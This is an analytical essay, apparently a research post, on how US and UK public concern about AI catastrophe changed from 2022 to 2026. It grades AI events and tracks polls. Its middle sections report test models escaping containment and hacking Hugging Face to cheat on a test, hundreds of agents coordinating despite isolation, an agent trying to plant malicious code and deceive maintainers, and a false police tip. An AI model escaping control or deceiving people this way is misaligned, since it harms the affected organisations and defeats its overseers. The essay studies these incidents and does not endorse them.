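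A model that can finish long technical projects unaided is closer to being able to run a cyberattack or speed up AI research, so time horizons are some evidence about catastrophic risk. But time horizons are measured on tasks with answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and the extrapolations from METR's data as 33 and 41 times longer. These multiples are uncertain because Naam compared workplace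 data with extrapolations, not with METR's direct measurements. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat "27 hours" as 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work.

### Claude Mythos and the mathematics results

On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, after finding descriptions of it in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic (2026) announced the model on April 7 and limited access to organisations that would use it to secure important software. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary, because Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

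After April, it became harder to suspect a publicity stunt. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The number comes from Anthropic, but the flaws were in other organisations' software, and those organisations had to repair them. The finding is partly good news, because the ability that helps attackers break in also lets defenders fix flaws first.

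The mathematics results showed great ability but no misbehaviour. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved within six months, while the previous record for a whole year was four.

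### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

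METR investigated the incident and reported on August 26 that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that only a few agents had escaped.

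The Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists other disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in at one company, and Google said that Gemini had hacked three. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal but had not reached personal information. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of another over safety concerns.

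Some incidents were minor. In July, a small Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the site that received it marked it as spam. An AI inventing evidence in a murder case is newsworthy, but it has little to do with catastrophe.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reported that by September 9, researchers were calling for AI development to slow down. These calls came after a series of real break-ins, unlike the letters of 2023. If concern rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether people were responding to the researchers or to the break-ins.

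### Are AI agents "going rogue"?

Many reports said that the agents had "gone rogue", implying that AI systems are beginning to escape human control. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents worked together despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, an agent tried to get malicious code into public software and deceive the real people who maintained it. METR had also documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The incidents changed some minds. *When AI goes rogue* (The Star, 2026) explains why its columnist no longer thought it premature to write about AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

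The opposing reading is that companies ran careless tests and journalists described the results in misleading human terms. The companies had asked these models to hack something. Anthropic's models were doing a hacking exercise with a fictional scenario, and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model access to the internet. Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The word suggests a model rebelling for its own purposes, while OpenAI's models seem to have been pursuing a high score on the test they had been given. Moody still finds it worrying that agents impersonated a real website administrator.

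Misconfiguration explains some of these cases much better than others. Meta's model had internet access because somebody had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI says its test gave the models no direct access to the internet and that they found a way out themselves, which is a more serious failure of containment than a misconfigured test. Anthropic didn't regard its own cases as purely technical either. It concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

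Moody is right about the word, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on it. A system that breaks into a company to get a better test score causes the same damage as one that does it out of a grudge. A catastrophe through loss of control requires a system that can do great harm and doesn't stop where its makers want it to. The Hugging Face incident gave some evidence of both.

The two readings also lead to different predictions. If faulty tests are the main problem, break-ins should become rare once companies repair their test environments. If the models' behaviour is the main problem, incidents should continue and also occur in ordinary work. The false police tip is a small example of an incident in ordinary work, because Anthropic had asked the model to carry out example tasks on web pages, not to hack anything. By early December 2026 it was too soon to tell which prediction was more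 accurate.

### A grading sheet

Each event can receive a score from 0 to 3 for each of four qualities:

- **Publicity:** 0 for specialist coverage only, 1 for a day or two of national news, 2 for about a week, and 3 for weeks of coverage that reaches people who don't follow technology.
- **Embarrassment:** 0 if there is nothing to mock, and 3 if mockery or disgust dominates the coverage.
- **Bearing on catastrophic risk:** the likelihood ratio for a newcomer who hasn't been following AI. A ratio below 1.1 scores 0, 1.1 to 1.5 scores 1, 1.5 to 3 scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. Good news gets a minus sign.
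- **Surprise:** how likely informed observers thought such an event was within the year. Above 80% scores 0, 40–80% scores 1, 10–40% scores 2, and below 10% scores 3.

Each event needs one score for how strongly it bears on AI risk and another for how surprising it was, because an event that should raise a newcomer's risk estimate may barely change that of an expert who expected it.

A grader can measure an event's publicity by counting news articles, but a plain count can mislead. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media reports of AI incidents, shows that incidents have been getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A count for 2026 would look high next to one for 2023 partly because there was more AI news of every kind.

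Surprise is difficult to score afterwards because people misremember what they expected, so written forecasts help. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks were harder, so the comparison is imprecise, but the year's progress was close to the original forecast. A grader who had read only Cotra's reaction to the February result would have overestimated how surprising it was.

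Some surprising results are reassuring, and a calendar that lists only alarming events will make any fall in concern look irrational. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, so its release rates about −1 for bearing, even though it was stronger than its predecessors.

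Ideally, several people would grade the events independently, without seeing any poll results, and publish their disagreements.

### Eleven events graded

These grades are judgements, and a careful grader could change many of them by a point.

| Event | Publicity | Embarrassment | Bearing | Surprise | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Showed the public abilities that specialists already knew about |
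| Bing's threats, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Empty threats, but Microsoft hadn't foreseen them |
| Open letters, 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No new result, but many signatories knew the technology well |
| Google's blunders, 2024 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | About as likely whether or not AI is dangerous |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Nobody can recall a strong model that people have downloaded |
| Biological-risk safeguards, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Anthropic could no longer rule out help with a weapon |
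| Grok's posts, 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Careless release, but no new ability |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Found serious flaws in software that nearly everyone uses |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Models escaped containment and attacked a real company |
| Mathematics results, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Research ability far beyond what most people expected |
| METR's 27 hours, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Much longer tasks, but close to the trend |

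People would disagree most about Hugging Face. Someone who thinks agents are escaping control might put the likelihood ratio at 4, which raises a newcomer's estimate from 5% to about 17%. Someone who blames the test might put it at 1.5, which raises the estimate to about 7%. The surprise score also depends on when it is given. A 2 would have been reasonable in July, when the event looked like the work of one or two agents, because researchers had long expected something of the kind. A 3 is justified now that 700 agents are known to have been involved.

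The score for the mathematics results depends on how a grader thinks a catastrophe would come about. If the main danger is AI speeding up its own development, a sudden leap in research ability could deserve a 3. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and a model that excels at them may still have poor judgement elsewhere, which would justify a 1. Someone mainly worried about misuse could give R1 a 2, while someone who thinks only the most advanced models matter could give it a 0. A cynic who suspects that AI executives like to make their products sound powerful could give the open letters a 0, though that motive is a less plausible explanation for the university scientists who signed.

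Pairs of events with opposite scores are best for comparing explanations. Anthropic's biological-risk safeguards got little publicity but had some bearing on catastrophe, while Grok's posts, 47 days later, got more publicity but had less bearing. If people respond to evidence, their risk estimates should have risen more after the safeguards than after the posts. The Hugging Face event is much less useful because it was famous, embarrassing, informative and surprising, so a rise in concern afterwards would fit almost any explanation.

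### Events that overlap, leak or come out late

Many events in the calendar are too close together for a poll to separate their effects. GPT-4 and the pause letter came eight days apart. Between September 18 and 28, 2026, the public learned of Google's break-ins, the Medicare breach, agents' visits to US government websites, OpenAI's training pause, its delayed model and attempts to hack a Canadian government site. When several events fall between two waves of a poll, an analyst should treat them as one cluster and not credit the change to the most famous one.

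Overlap between events also weakens their combined evidence. The testing company Irregular ran the tests in Meta's and Google's cases, and it said Meta's involved a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Suppose each of three break-ins has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 8, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 30%. If one faulty set-up caused all three, the combined ratio would be close to 2, and the estimate would rise only to about 9.5%. These cases probably fall between the two, since the same mistake affected different companies' models.

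An *event window* is the period just before and after an event in which an analyst looks for a change in answers. If the news leaks, the window should be set around the date it first gets out. Mythos leaked on March 26, twelve days before Anthropic's announcement, so a poll taken on April 1 would be a poor "before" reading. The announcement can still count as a separate event, but only for what it added, such as the decision to restrict access.

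An event disclosed late needs two dates, when it happened and when it was disclosed, and the second is the one that matters for public opinion. The Medicare breach happened on June 18, while Annenberg was interviewing for its summer survey, but Albanese didn't reveal it until September 24, so it can't have affected the answers. The effect of the Hugging Face intrusion is less clear. The company announced it a week before OpenAI took responsibility, and Annenberg's interviews ended on July 19, between the two announcements, so a few of the last respondents may have heard about it.

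For judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous, when an event happened matters more than when it was disclosed. Gemini's hacks took place in May and the Medicare breach in June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. They were disclosed after that attack, which made it seem to begin a sudden wave of break-ins. Part of this apparent wave appeared because companies searched their records after July, and Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The quiet spring of 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed at the time.

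When the account of an event changes substantially, the new version should have its own entry, graded only on the information it adds. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 21–24 came after OpenAI's announcement but before METR's report on August 26. Its respondents could have known that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but not that there were about 700 of them.

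## Public concern from ChatGPT to the end of 2025

On April 3, 2023, twelve days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, 46% of Americans told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern did not simply follow AI's abilities after that, since the share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, even though models were much stronger, and then rose to 43% by June 2025.

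### YouGov's extinction question

Leaving out the March 2024 wave, when YouGov (2024) found 39% concerned, makes the decline look steeper than it was. "Not concerned" in the table combines "not very concerned" and "not concerned at all." Dashes mark figures missing from YouGov's summaries.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | 40% | 13% |
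| Apr 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% | – | – |
| Nov 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | 47% | 11% |
| Mar 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% | 44% | about 17% |
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | – | – |
| Mar 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% | 49% | 15% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% | – | – |

No single drop is statistically significant once the standard errors allow for YouGov's weighting, but the total decline from April 2023 to late 2024 is about five standard errors. A decline this gradual is hard to attribute to any one event.

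YouGov also changed its sample, from all adults in the first poll and its repeat that November to adult citizens in March 2024. The change probably made little difference, because YouGov's second poll of April 2023 covered citizens and also found 46%.

Differences between the questionnaires are a bigger problem. The first poll had only three questions. In March 2025, YouGov put the extinction question tenth, after asking about 15 other possible harms, including deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) and lost jobs. Thinking about deepfakes first might make extinction seem far-fetched, or it might make people more worried. The surrounding questions could therefore explain some of the fall between 2023 and 2024.

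Most of the lost concern became lack of concern rather than uncertainty. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the concerned share fell nine points, the unconcerned share rose nine, and the "not sure" share rose two (the changes don't sum to zero because of rounding). In the winter of 2023–24, however, uncertainty rose by about six points, while concern fell four and lack of concern fell three.

Respondents who chose "concerned" may have meant that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they actually felt anxious (Rethink Priorities, 2023). In Rethink Priorities' own April 2023 poll, 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 9% thought AI-caused extinction was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that Americans' median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was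 around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. YouGov's series can't show whether any of these probabilities changed.

### The rise of 2023

YouGov first asked its question after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter had all appeared, so it has no earlier baseline. Pew had already been asking whether people felt more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who felt more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By early August 2023 it had reached 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion".

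Public concern about AI had not yet risen when Pew ran its December 2022 survey, after ChatGPT's release. It rose over the following months, as more people used or heard about chatbots.

Between December and August, concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33%, but this can't account for the overall rise in concern, because in both surveys they were less concerned than people who had heard a little. Either the news had become more worrying or people had begun to react to it differently.

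The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey allows a longer comparison. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports answers to the same questions from 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. The share agreeing that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%, and the share agreeing that it may harm "me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The second rise looks larger partly because it started lower and had more room to grow. The odds of agreeing rose by similar factors, 1.31 and 1.38, so concern grew about personal harm as well as about remote, large-scale dangers.

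The AIMS waves also began well before ChatGPT. In 2022, between the first wave and ChatGPT's release, Google engineer Blake Lemoine set off a worldwide discussion by arguing that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Some of the change may date from then.

A YouGov tracker asks people in Britain to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. YouGov (2023) reported a rise to 17%, soon after scientists and AI executives signed the extinction statement. AI was the only cause on the list to gain. But the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime was no higher than the year before, at 9–11%, so AI had become more salient without raising people's estimate of the risk.

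That YouGov tracker can move much faster after a sufficiently frightening event. The share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose from 43% in January 2022 to 61% within weeks, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February. The share choosing AI rose ten points in the 15 months before the 2023 reading, but nobody knows when in that period the rise happened.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know about extinction risks, instead asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and reports the share who mention AI, robots or computers. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes samples of 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Its author calls the method rough and says some participants don't take every question seriously. Still, the share mentioning AI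 has risen in every survey.

| Measure | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited (US) | 37%, then 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Anthis and colleagues: AI may harm future generations (US) | 69% | 75% | – | – | – |
| YouGov: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (UK) | 7% | 17% | – | – | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory: AI named without prompting (US) | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |

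All four measures rose between 2021–22 and 2023, so the increase was almost certainly real. Its cause is much less clear, because Bing's threats, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came within about two months, and Pew's survey also followed the extinction statement. The public could have been responding to embarrassing failures like Bing's, or to trusted messengers through the pause letter and the extinction statement. The extinction statement can't have started the rise, though, because the Observatory's figure had already reached 12% in April 2023, before the statement was published.

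### Did the public relax in 2024?

Other measures of concern about AI fell along with concern about extinction. In an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, according to Allwork.Space, and adults over 30 accounted for most of the change. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56% thought the harm and good were about equal. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society fell from 42% in March 2024 to 34% that December.

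Pew's measure of unease about AI in daily life barely moved, though, and the Observatory's measure of how often people mention AI as a way humanity might end rose a little. The drop was only in how likely people were to say that extinction concerned them.

One possible explanation is that the novelty wore off. ChatGPT astonished people in early 2023 but had become ordinary by late 2024, and they may have stopped thinking about where it could lead. If so, fewer people should have brought up AI unprompted, and milder worries should have faded along with fear of extinction.

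Neither happened. The Observatory's samples are small, but the rise from 12% to 15% makes a true fall of more than about three points unlikely. The share of people concerned in Pew's surveys fell by one point between 2023 and 2024. So the public did not forget about AI, though the alarm of spring 2023 may have worn off while general unease stayed. Concern about nuclear war faded in a similar way in Britain, where the share choosing it in the tracker had fallen from 61% to 55% by 2023.

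Another explanation is that chatbots reassured people by making fewer threats and giving more useful answers. People who regularly use a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, may find it hard to imagine one causing a global catastrophe. Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, similarly said in Bentley-Gallup (2024) that concern about AI's harmfulness had decreased as Americans became more familiar with it.

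The most frequent users of AI were the most worried about extinction, contrary to the idea that familiarity reassures people. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users were not just more anxious in general. Late in 2024, MarketingProfs reported that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points more than the public as a whole.

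Age explains some of this, because young people use AI more and worry about extinction more. But young people's answers also weaken the reassurance explanation. If pleasant conversations with chatbots had reduced concern, it should have fallen most among the young, who use AI more. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell only from 30% to 27% between 2023 and 2024. It fell much more among older adults.

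Americans' trust in AI changed little in the year after March 2024, even though the share who reported using any AI tools rose from 44% to 55%. In March 2024, 45% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, 55% to make unbiased decisions and 62% to make ethical ones. A year later the figures were 43%, 55% and 65%.

These comparisons miss most of the fall in extinction concern, which came before YouGov's trust figures start in March 2024. Reassurance might have worked early and then stopped, or it might have affected only everyday worries. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. But people can find AI useful, expect it to do good and still worry that it could end humanity.

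The third explanation is that people had already taken the danger into account. Someone who expected AI to become much smarter had no reason to become more worried in 2024 when it did. YouGov's polling gives this some support. In March 2024, 58% of respondents thought AI already was more intelligent than people or probably would be, and a year later 60% did.

But if people had already taken the danger fully into account, their concern should have stayed flat, and extinction concern fell by ten points. For it to fall, events must also have turned out better than people had feared, and the world's survival to the end of 2024 is too little good news to explain a drop that large. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance of extinction within ten years in April 2023, spread evenly over the decade. After 18 months without a catastrophe, their estimate for the remaining years should have dropped only to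 about 17.5%. Anticipating the danger could explain why stronger models did not raise Pew's figure, but not why YouGov's figure fell.

A narrow version of the novelty explanation is the most likely. YouGov first asked its question when extinction was in the news, and the alarm faded over the next year and a half even though people's expectations of AI did not change much. The longer questionnaires may also have helped lower the figure. Confirming this would require polls that asked the same question before the pause letter, and YouGov's series has none.

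Public concern about extinction kept falling through Google's two embarrassing AI failures of 2024, the inaccurate historical images in February and the advice to put glue on pizza in May. The glue advice might even have reduced fear by making AI look too incompetent to be dangerous. Even if it did, the belief that AI would eventually outsmart people held steady.

### The rise of spring 2025

Some well-known events happened at the wrong time to have caused the six-point rise in extinction concern between early March and the end of June 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January, before the March interviews, and concern was only one point higher in March than in late 2024. Grok's antisemitic posts came a week after the June poll closed.

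YouGov asked about AI's effect on society more often than about extinction, and the share expecting a negative effect rose from 40% in March to 41% in April and 47% in June. If extinction concern followed a similar path, most of its rise came after the April poll. That makes METR's first time-horizon results, published on March 19, an unlikely cause, and few people outside the field heard of them.

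The event that fits best is Anthropic's introduction of biological-risk safeguards on May 22, which was relevant to catastrophic risk. But it got little publicity, and news about weapons should have made people worry about weapons in particular. In YouGov's March survey, 42% were very concerned about "the creation of harmful weapons", one of the 15 harms listed, but YouGov (2025) did not include it among the increases it highlighted in June.

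Those increases were in concern about much more ordinary things. The share very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and drive, and less face-to-face contact also rose five points. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose most, from 43% to 50%. Distrust of its ability to make unbiased decisions and to make ethical ones rose by only about two points each.

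People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and fear of extinction rose along with their other concerns. If an event had changed people's minds about catastrophe, concern about extinction should have risen more than worries about screen time, but it didn't. Distrust of AI's answers, the complaint most closely related to AI's visible, embarrassing mistakes, rose slightly more than concern about extinction. However, YouGov highlighted only four of the 15 harms and may have chosen those that increased most.

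Fear of job losses is a poor explanation for the rise in concern about extinction in June 2025. In late May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But in June, about 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, almost exactly the same share as in 2023 and 2024. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. The warning may have changed how people saw the economy later. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with the prediction a year after Amodei made it.

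Deepfakes are a more likely cause, since anyone online can come across one, whereas very few people will ever read a biological-risk assessment. But concern about deepfakes rose no faster than concern about dependence or creativity, so there is no reason to single them out. Pew Research Center (2025), reporting on a survey from the same month, also emphasised Americans' concern about AI's effect on some human abilities.

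Other pollsters did not find a general rise in pessimism that spring. Pew's concerned share was 50% in June 2025, one point lower than the year before. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a "more harm than good" share of 31% in both 2024 and 2025, before a rise to 39% in 2026. Either YouGov's opt-in panel had come to include more pessimists, or its questions covered a change in opinion that the other pollsters' questions did not. The second explanation is plausible for extinction, which neither Pew's question nor Gallup's mentions, but less convincing for the effect on society, which is close to what Gallup asks about.

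Pew and Gallup do agree that concern rose among adults under 30. From 2024 to 2025, Pew's concerned share in this group rose from 39% to 47%, and Gallup's "more harm" share rose from 27% to 36%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a further rise to 55% in 2026. Pew's overall figure stayed flat because concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 52% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. An event frightening enough to change national opinion should have moved both groups in the same direction. Young people are more likely to have encountered AI at college or in a first job, though neither poll tests whether this explains their growing concern.

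### The second half of 2025

YouGov's extinction series has no reading after June in 2025, so it is unknown whether that month's rise lasted. YouGov's question about AI's effects on society gives a hint. In August, a month after Grok praised Hitler, 45% expected negative effects, slightly fewer than in June. Any effect of Grok's posts on this measure was too small or too brief to show.

Several later polls don't extend the extinction series because they surveyed a different country or asked a different question. YouGov gave Americans the British tracker's question in August 2025, and 16% chose AI. That is close to Britain's 17% in 2023, but it can't show a trend in either country. In December, YouGov reported that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, which is a much easier statement to agree with than naming AI as one of three likely causes of extinction.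 In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025). Seven months earlier, 60% had told YouGov that AI already had surpassed people or probably would, so many people evidently say "likely" to whichever possibility a pollster describes.

The Observatory's figure for December 2025 was 24%, up from 15% in April 2024. The rise is 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the 20 months between the two surveys contain most of the calendar's events for 2024 and all of those for 2025, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them. The 24% who named AI unaided is also surprisingly high, because only 16% of YouGov's sample picked AI from a list in August, which should be easier. Prolific's participants may pay more attention to AI than most Americans do, or YouGov's long list,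 which included asteroids and the death of the bees, may have drawn choices away from AI.

Another poll gives better evidence that general opinion changed late in the year. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. In July 2025, less than a month after YouGov found attitudes worsening, 48% said good and 28% said bad. By mid-December, voters were almost evenly split again, 41% to 40%.

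The share of "bad" answers rose 12 points within five months, more than any change in YouGov's spring figures. Concern about jobs is a more plausible explanation for this later change than for the spring one. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% by March 2026. In Napolitan's December poll, 77% of voters were concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs.

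## Public concern during the events of 2026

Serious evidence about AI risk arrived faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, but the clearest rise in negative opinion had already happened by March. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the poll of March 19–23, 2026, 55% said so. That poll took place before Anthropic's Mythos model leaked and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At the end of September, after the break-ins and a series of public calls to slow AI down, the figure was 53%.

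The summer's events may still have affected public concern. Someone can fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse, and pollsters asked about catastrophe too rarely to detect a sudden change.

### Questions asked more than once

Only a few survey questions have comparable results from before and after the main events. The spring figures on extinction and society come from YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens. The other figures come from Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Gallup and Reuters.

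| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change in points | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44%, Apr 2025 | 55%, Mar 19–23, 2026 | +11 | Biological-risk safeguards, Grok's posts, Opus 4.6 |
| Quinnipiac: same question | 55%, Mar 19–23 | 53%, published Sept 30 | −2 | Mythos, the break-ins, calls to slow down |
| YouGov: concerned about extinction | 43%, June 27–30, 2025 | 45%, Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | +2 | Grok's posts, Opus 4.6, the Mythos leak |
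| YouGov: negative effects on society | 47%, June 27–30, 2025 | 46%, Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | −1 | Same as above |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the US | 42%, Feb 17–Mar 20 | 39%, June 16–July 19 | −2 | Mythos |
| Annenberg: oppose local data centers | 49%, Feb 17–Mar 20 | 61%, June 16–July 19 | +12 | Mythos |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | +8 | One reading a year, so too many to separate |
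| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 | +6 | Same as above |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | 36%, August | 39%, Sept 17–20 | +3 | METR's report on Hugging Face, calls to slow down |

The large increases were in concern about everyday harm, jobs and data centers. On the two general questions that pollsters asked both before and after Mythos arrived, the share of negative answers fell slightly. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is small enough to be due to chance.

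### Opinion before the summer

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too large to be chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the 2025 poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is just under five points. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the net increase therefore seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion.

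Respondents' opinion of the industry worsened between the two surveys. The share who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, according to the trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Respondents were not reacting to any increase in AI's influence on their own lives, since 21% said in both surveys that AI affected their daily lives "a lot".

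Most of the apparent disagreement between YouGov's and Quinnipiac's figures comes from the starting date. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society barely changed between June 2025 and spring 2026. But in April 2025, the month of Quinnipiac's earlier poll, it was 41%, and it had risen five points by spring 2026. Most of that increase came before July 2025. Quinnipiac has no data from between its two polls, so the increase it found could have happened at any time between them.

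Concern about AI ending the human race had jumped to 43% in June 2025, and it was still at 45% in the spring survey nine months later. That is eight points above the March 2025 figure, a difference of nearly three standard errors after allowing for weighting. The earlier jump was therefore probably not due to one sample with unusually many worried respondents.

The share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information fell from 50% in June 2025 to 45% in spring 2026. The drop is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. But if fear of extinction were mainly a reaction to chatbots' visible mistakes, it should have fallen too, and it didn't.

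In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a survey from January 8–10, 26% of respondents expected AI to have positive effects on society. By the beginning of April, 31% did. The increase is about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence, but it makes a steady rise in pessimism less likely.

### Mythos and the Annenberg panel

The news about Claude Mythos is a good test of whether people respond to evidence about dangerous capabilities, because it was serious and well publicised and contained little to mock.

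YouGov's spring survey can't serve as the "after" measurement because its interviews ended five days before Anthropic's announcement. They began five days after the leak, so some respondents could have read about the model, but not about the decision to restrict it.

Annenberg's surveys are much better for this purpose. The first wave ended six days before the leak, the second began ten weeks after the announcement, and most respondents took part in both. Among those people, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. Mythos may have worried people for a few weeks in April, but any lasting increase it caused in general pessimism was either small or offset by something else.

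One reason may be that the news didn't reach many people who weren't already following AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second. Another may be the question, which asks about AI's overall impact over ten years. A respondent who decided that AI had become both more dangerous and more useful could have given the same answer as before. Annenberg did not ask about catastrophe in either wave, so the panel data don't show whether fear of one rose.

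### After the break-ins

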